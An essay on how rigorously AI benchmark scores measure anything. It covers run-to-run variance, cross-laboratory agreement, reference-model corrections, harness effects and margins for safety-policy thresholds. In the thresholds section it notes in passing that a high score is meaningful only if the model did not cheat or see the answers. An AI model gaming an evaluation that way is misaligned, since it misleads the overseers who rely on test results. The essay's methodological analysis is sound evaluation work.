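Measurement can be rigorous in several ways, and a field can achieve some without the others. A laboratory may get the same result when it repeats a procedure. Different laboratories may get the same result from that procedure, and different procedures may agree with each other. The unit may keep its size for years, and the number may predict something people care about. For example, a buyer and seller can use the Rockwell hardness number on a steel certificate to settle a dispute, even if that number is a poor guide to how long the part will last.

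### Repeating a test

A number defined by a procedure can be very repeatable. In hardness testing, day-to-day changes added only a few hundredths of a point to the uncertainty of NIST's test block. Scores for AI agents vary much more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports tests of three models in two harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The tests also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. Ten runs of the same set-up gave scores that spanned 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model deterministic, partly because the software that runs large models rounds and groups its calculations differently each time. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text,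 and small differences grew into different solutions.

How much scores vary between repeated runs depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests of software tool use, reports 23 full runs of one 95-task set-up, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that variation arose because a language model wrote new grading criteria for every run. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index over five runs, although half of its 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Rankings can be steadier than scores. In three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the top two agents and the last kept their places, and only close neighbours swapped.

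Repeatability is the achievement for which AI evaluation has the best evidence, and testers can improve it by doing more runs. Averaging ten independent runs reduces a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.5, at ten times the cost. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows that advice. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government testers in which uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is partly arithmetic, because going from five runs to ten removes only about 30% of the remaining scatter.

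### Comparing laboratories and procedures

AI evaluation has few studies like the one in which sixteen laboratories measured growth hormone by the same method. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party.

For the other pairs, they flagged differences above 5%. These occurred in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties had reported, but in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) of results that came from more than one organisation. The rate therefore depends heavily on the grouping, and the 5% limit does not account for chance variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two of them will differ by more than 5 points about 2% of the time. With the tool-use benchmark's standard deviation of 5.4 points, they will do so about half the time.

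The laboratories may not have followed the same procedure either. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection, and compared the scores question by question with the official records. In one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different questions for the rerun. In another, one model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored a little higher. Laboratories can find and fix such faults only if they compare results question by question. Many developers do not rerun rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with published weights and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

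The exercise that Seah and colleagues describe is the closest of these to a WHO collaborative study, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. But it was meant to study testing methods, and Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and data leaks for everyone. The other participants translated tasks and annotated the answers, and France and South Korea ran variations. The exercise therefore does not show whether nine laboratories would get the same score.

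Agreement between different procedures is harder to achieve. Clinical chemists have it for glycated haemoglobin, where an equation converts results between two methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested for a weaker property, agreement in ranking, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests often agreed as well with tests of other abilities as with each other. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

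Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether capability benchmarks agree only because newer models do better on all of them, using 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks from one leaderboard. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The main common factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and for about 60% after Zhu removed the trend with release date. Release date therefore does not explain all of the agreement, but similar rankings do not provide an equation for converting scores on one benchmark into scores on another.

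### Constancy and prediction

WHO tries to keep each International Unit the same size for decades. AI scores can change much sooner, as METR's time horizons did when METR replaced its task suite. Epoch's index also depends on the prompts, harness and computing power used for each benchmark, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges.

Glycated haemoglobin is again the example to follow for prediction, because the American diabetes trial tied its values to patients' health. There is little comparable evidence for AI benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they "often fail to predict real-world performance", and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check them against the results of deployment. A study of commonsense tests, also titled *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), calls the relationship between scores and practical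 usefulness "relatively unmapped".

Zhu's study shows that some prediction is possible between tests. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work from the other eleven benchmarks. Several underlying factors predicted slightly better than a single general index with linear statistical methods, and worse with methods that use decision trees. But the outcomes were also benchmark scores. A study like the diabetes trial would have to record the scores of many AI systems and then follow what happened to the people and firms that used them.

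### What a reference model can correct

An AI laboratory can run a reference model alongside a new one, as an antibody laboratory runs the standard alongside a patient's serum. Suppose laboratory 1 scores the reference model at 50% and the new model at 60%, while laboratory 2, with a less helpful harness, scores them at 40% and 50%. The two laboratories' scores for the new model differ by 10 points.

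To compare the two models, each laboratory converts its scores to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of tasks solved, and subtracts:

laboratory 1: ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.405 − 0 = 0.405

laboratory 2: ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0 + 0.405 = 0.405

In both laboratories the new model's odds of success are 1.5 times the reference's, and its score is 10 percentage points higher. If the odds ratio stayed the same in a much harsher set-up where the reference scored 10%, the new model would score 14.3%, a lead of only 4.3 points.

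The correction works because laboratory 2's harness multiplies both models' odds by the same factor. It would fail if laboratory 2 adopted a harness that helped only the new model, perhaps one designed by that model's developer.

| Set-up | Reference model | New model | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.405 |
| Laboratory 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.405 |
| Laboratory 2, new harness | 40% | 70% | 1.253 |

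If laboratory 2 uses the reference to predict the new model's score in laboratory 1, it gets 78%, but laboratory 1 measured 60%. The reference scored 40% with both harnesses, so laboratory 2 cannot tell from that score that anything has changed.

The gap between two real models can depend on the harness. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, two models tuned for programming. On a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%. On R2E-Gym, the harness used in DeepSWE-preview's training, the scores were 34.4% and 34.9%. With DeepSWE-preview as the reference, Devstral-2's lead in log-odds falls from 1.34 to 0.02. Run-to-run standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points are too small to explain Devstral-2's drop of almost 29 points.

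*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which one harness change tripled the gap between two Claude models. That evidence is weaker because each test had only 15 tasks, and one score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, in an identical rerun.

### Five practices and their costs

The easiest practice is to put the procedure in the unit, as ASTM did with the letters S and W for steel and tungsten carbide balls. The unit for an AI score would then include the benchmark version, harness, settings, number of runs and scoring rule. These details can change the score substantially. On the same harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. The scoring rule can matter even more. On R2E-Gym, the model solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% at least once in five, but only 15.5% in all five. These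 are three different measurands, and which one matters to a user depends on whether the user can check answers and retry.

Labelling costs little money but requires disclosure. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported. They found that developers documented none of the basic settings and outsiders documented only 16.6% of them. Even a complete label can fail if journalists and buyers drop it, and a label can show that two scores are not comparable but cannot make them comparable.

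The DeepSWE-preview example shows why testers should also check that the reference behaves like the models they want to measure. They could adapt the commutability test, using AI models in place of patients' samples. Testers would run a candidate reference and a varied group of models on two harnesses, and accept the candidate only if its shift in log-odds between harnesses were close enough to the group's average shift.

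Such a test uses many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The 60,000 attempts in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used 25.58 billion, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, testing five models on two harnesses, with ten runs of 500 tasks for each pairing, would take about 21 billion. The verdict is most likely to fail by going out of date, since a new model may be able to use tools that no model in the study could.

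Several methods are better than one when their errors are independent. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Testers should therefore choose methods that differ in format, because averaging may not remove a bias the methods share. Every extra method also means more tasks to write and keep secret. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks suggests that an average would often combine different quantities, as the average of immunoassays and bioassays did. In that case testers should publish separate scores, even though many users want a single number.

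When a benchmark changes, testers should run the old and new versions side by side on the same models, as METR did, though this requires a period of double testing. They could also keep an early reference model and run it at every change, so that errors do not accumulate unseen from one version to the next. This is easier in AI than in biology, because a custodian who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly and never run out. These comparisons fail if companies withdraw their old models, or if models improve so quickly that old ones score near zero on the new version and new ones near 100% on the old. Changes to the software that runs a reference model may also alter its scores, even if its weights stay the same.

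WHO's standards have custodians that do not depend on the manufacturers whose products they measure, and AI references need custodians with the same independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and publish their findings without undue influence from developers or suppliers of computing power. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves and to continue for years. In the three joint exercises of the international network of government testers, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model.

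An independent custodian needs money for computing, staff and access, and few countries have provided it. A formally independent custodian can still rely on a developer's free credits, which the developer can withdraw after an unwelcome result. A reference model with public weights reduces that risk for the reference, but testers still need the developer's permission to run a closed model.

### Claims that stay out of reach

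Good practice would not make "twice as capable" meaningful. A balance can show that one weight equals two equal weights together, which gives "twice as heavy" a meaning before anyone chooses a unit. AI testers have no accepted way to add capabilities. Five attempts raise DeepSWE-preview's score from 34.4% to 52.9%, but nobody would call that five times the capability. The ratios that Romero and colleagues claim compare only how rare an ability is among people. Testers can still make sound claims about ratios of something they have defined, such as "1.5 times the odds of success on this benchmark with this harness" or "twice the time horizon on this task suite".

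For a related reason, testers cannot state an uncertainty for a model's true capability. An uncertainty describes doubt about a measurand, so someone has to specify the measurand first. The 23 runs of the tool-use benchmark had a mean of 69.4% and a standard error of about 1.1 points, which supports an interval of roughly 67% to 72% for the average over endless repetitions of the same set-up. If the tasks were a random sample from a defined population of tasks, testers could also calculate an uncertainty for the average score across that population. Neither interval would apply to "skill with tools", because nobody has defined it as a quantity.

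### Thresholds in safety policies

Many decisions depend on conventional numbers. Doctors diagnose diabetes at a glycated haemoglobin of 6.5%, and factories reject gears that are too hard. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that AI risk thresholds often use measurable indicators such as the results of model evaluations. A threshold can use a conventional score if the policy fixes the procedure, including the harness and the number of runs, and the evidence for the limit comes from the same procedure. The policy also needs a rule for converting the limit when the benchmark changes, because a new version could otherwise loosen the limit without anyone deciding to.

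Even without evidence that the score predicts harm, the threshold can trigger action, such as closer testing or stronger security, but it cannot certify safety. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, if it did not cheat or see the answers. A low score may only show that the testers used a poor harness. Seah and colleagues conclude that giving agents a broader set of tools appears to bring out their highest performance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how hard it is to prove that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. A policy that treats scores below the threshold as proof of safety therefore rewards weak testing.

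The limit also needs a margin. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards at 60%, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model whose long-run average is 61% will score below 60% in about one run in four. If the tester acts at 57% instead, the model will score below that threshold in fewer than one run in 200. But a model that averages 58%, which is under the limit, will trigger the safeguards in about three runs in four.

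The *Singapore Consensus* presents it as a benefit of better metrology that it would reduce "the need for large safety margins". The example supports this. If the tester averages ten runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points, and the tester can trigger the safeguards at 59%. The model at 61% will almost never escape them, and the model at 58% will trigger them only about 2% of the time. A narrower margin spares developers needless work and makes the policy easier to defend.

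The risk is that testers will narrow the margin because they have reduced the part of the uncertainty that is easiest to measure. If the choice of harness adds an uncertainty of 10 points, which is modest compared with Devstral-2's drop, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 10²), or 10.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it only to 10.0. A margin of two standard deviations should therefore stay at about 20 points, even though the error bar for repeated runs is now about a third as wide. To narrow the margin safely, the testers would have to spend their money on trying more harnesses, and they might find that it should have been wider.
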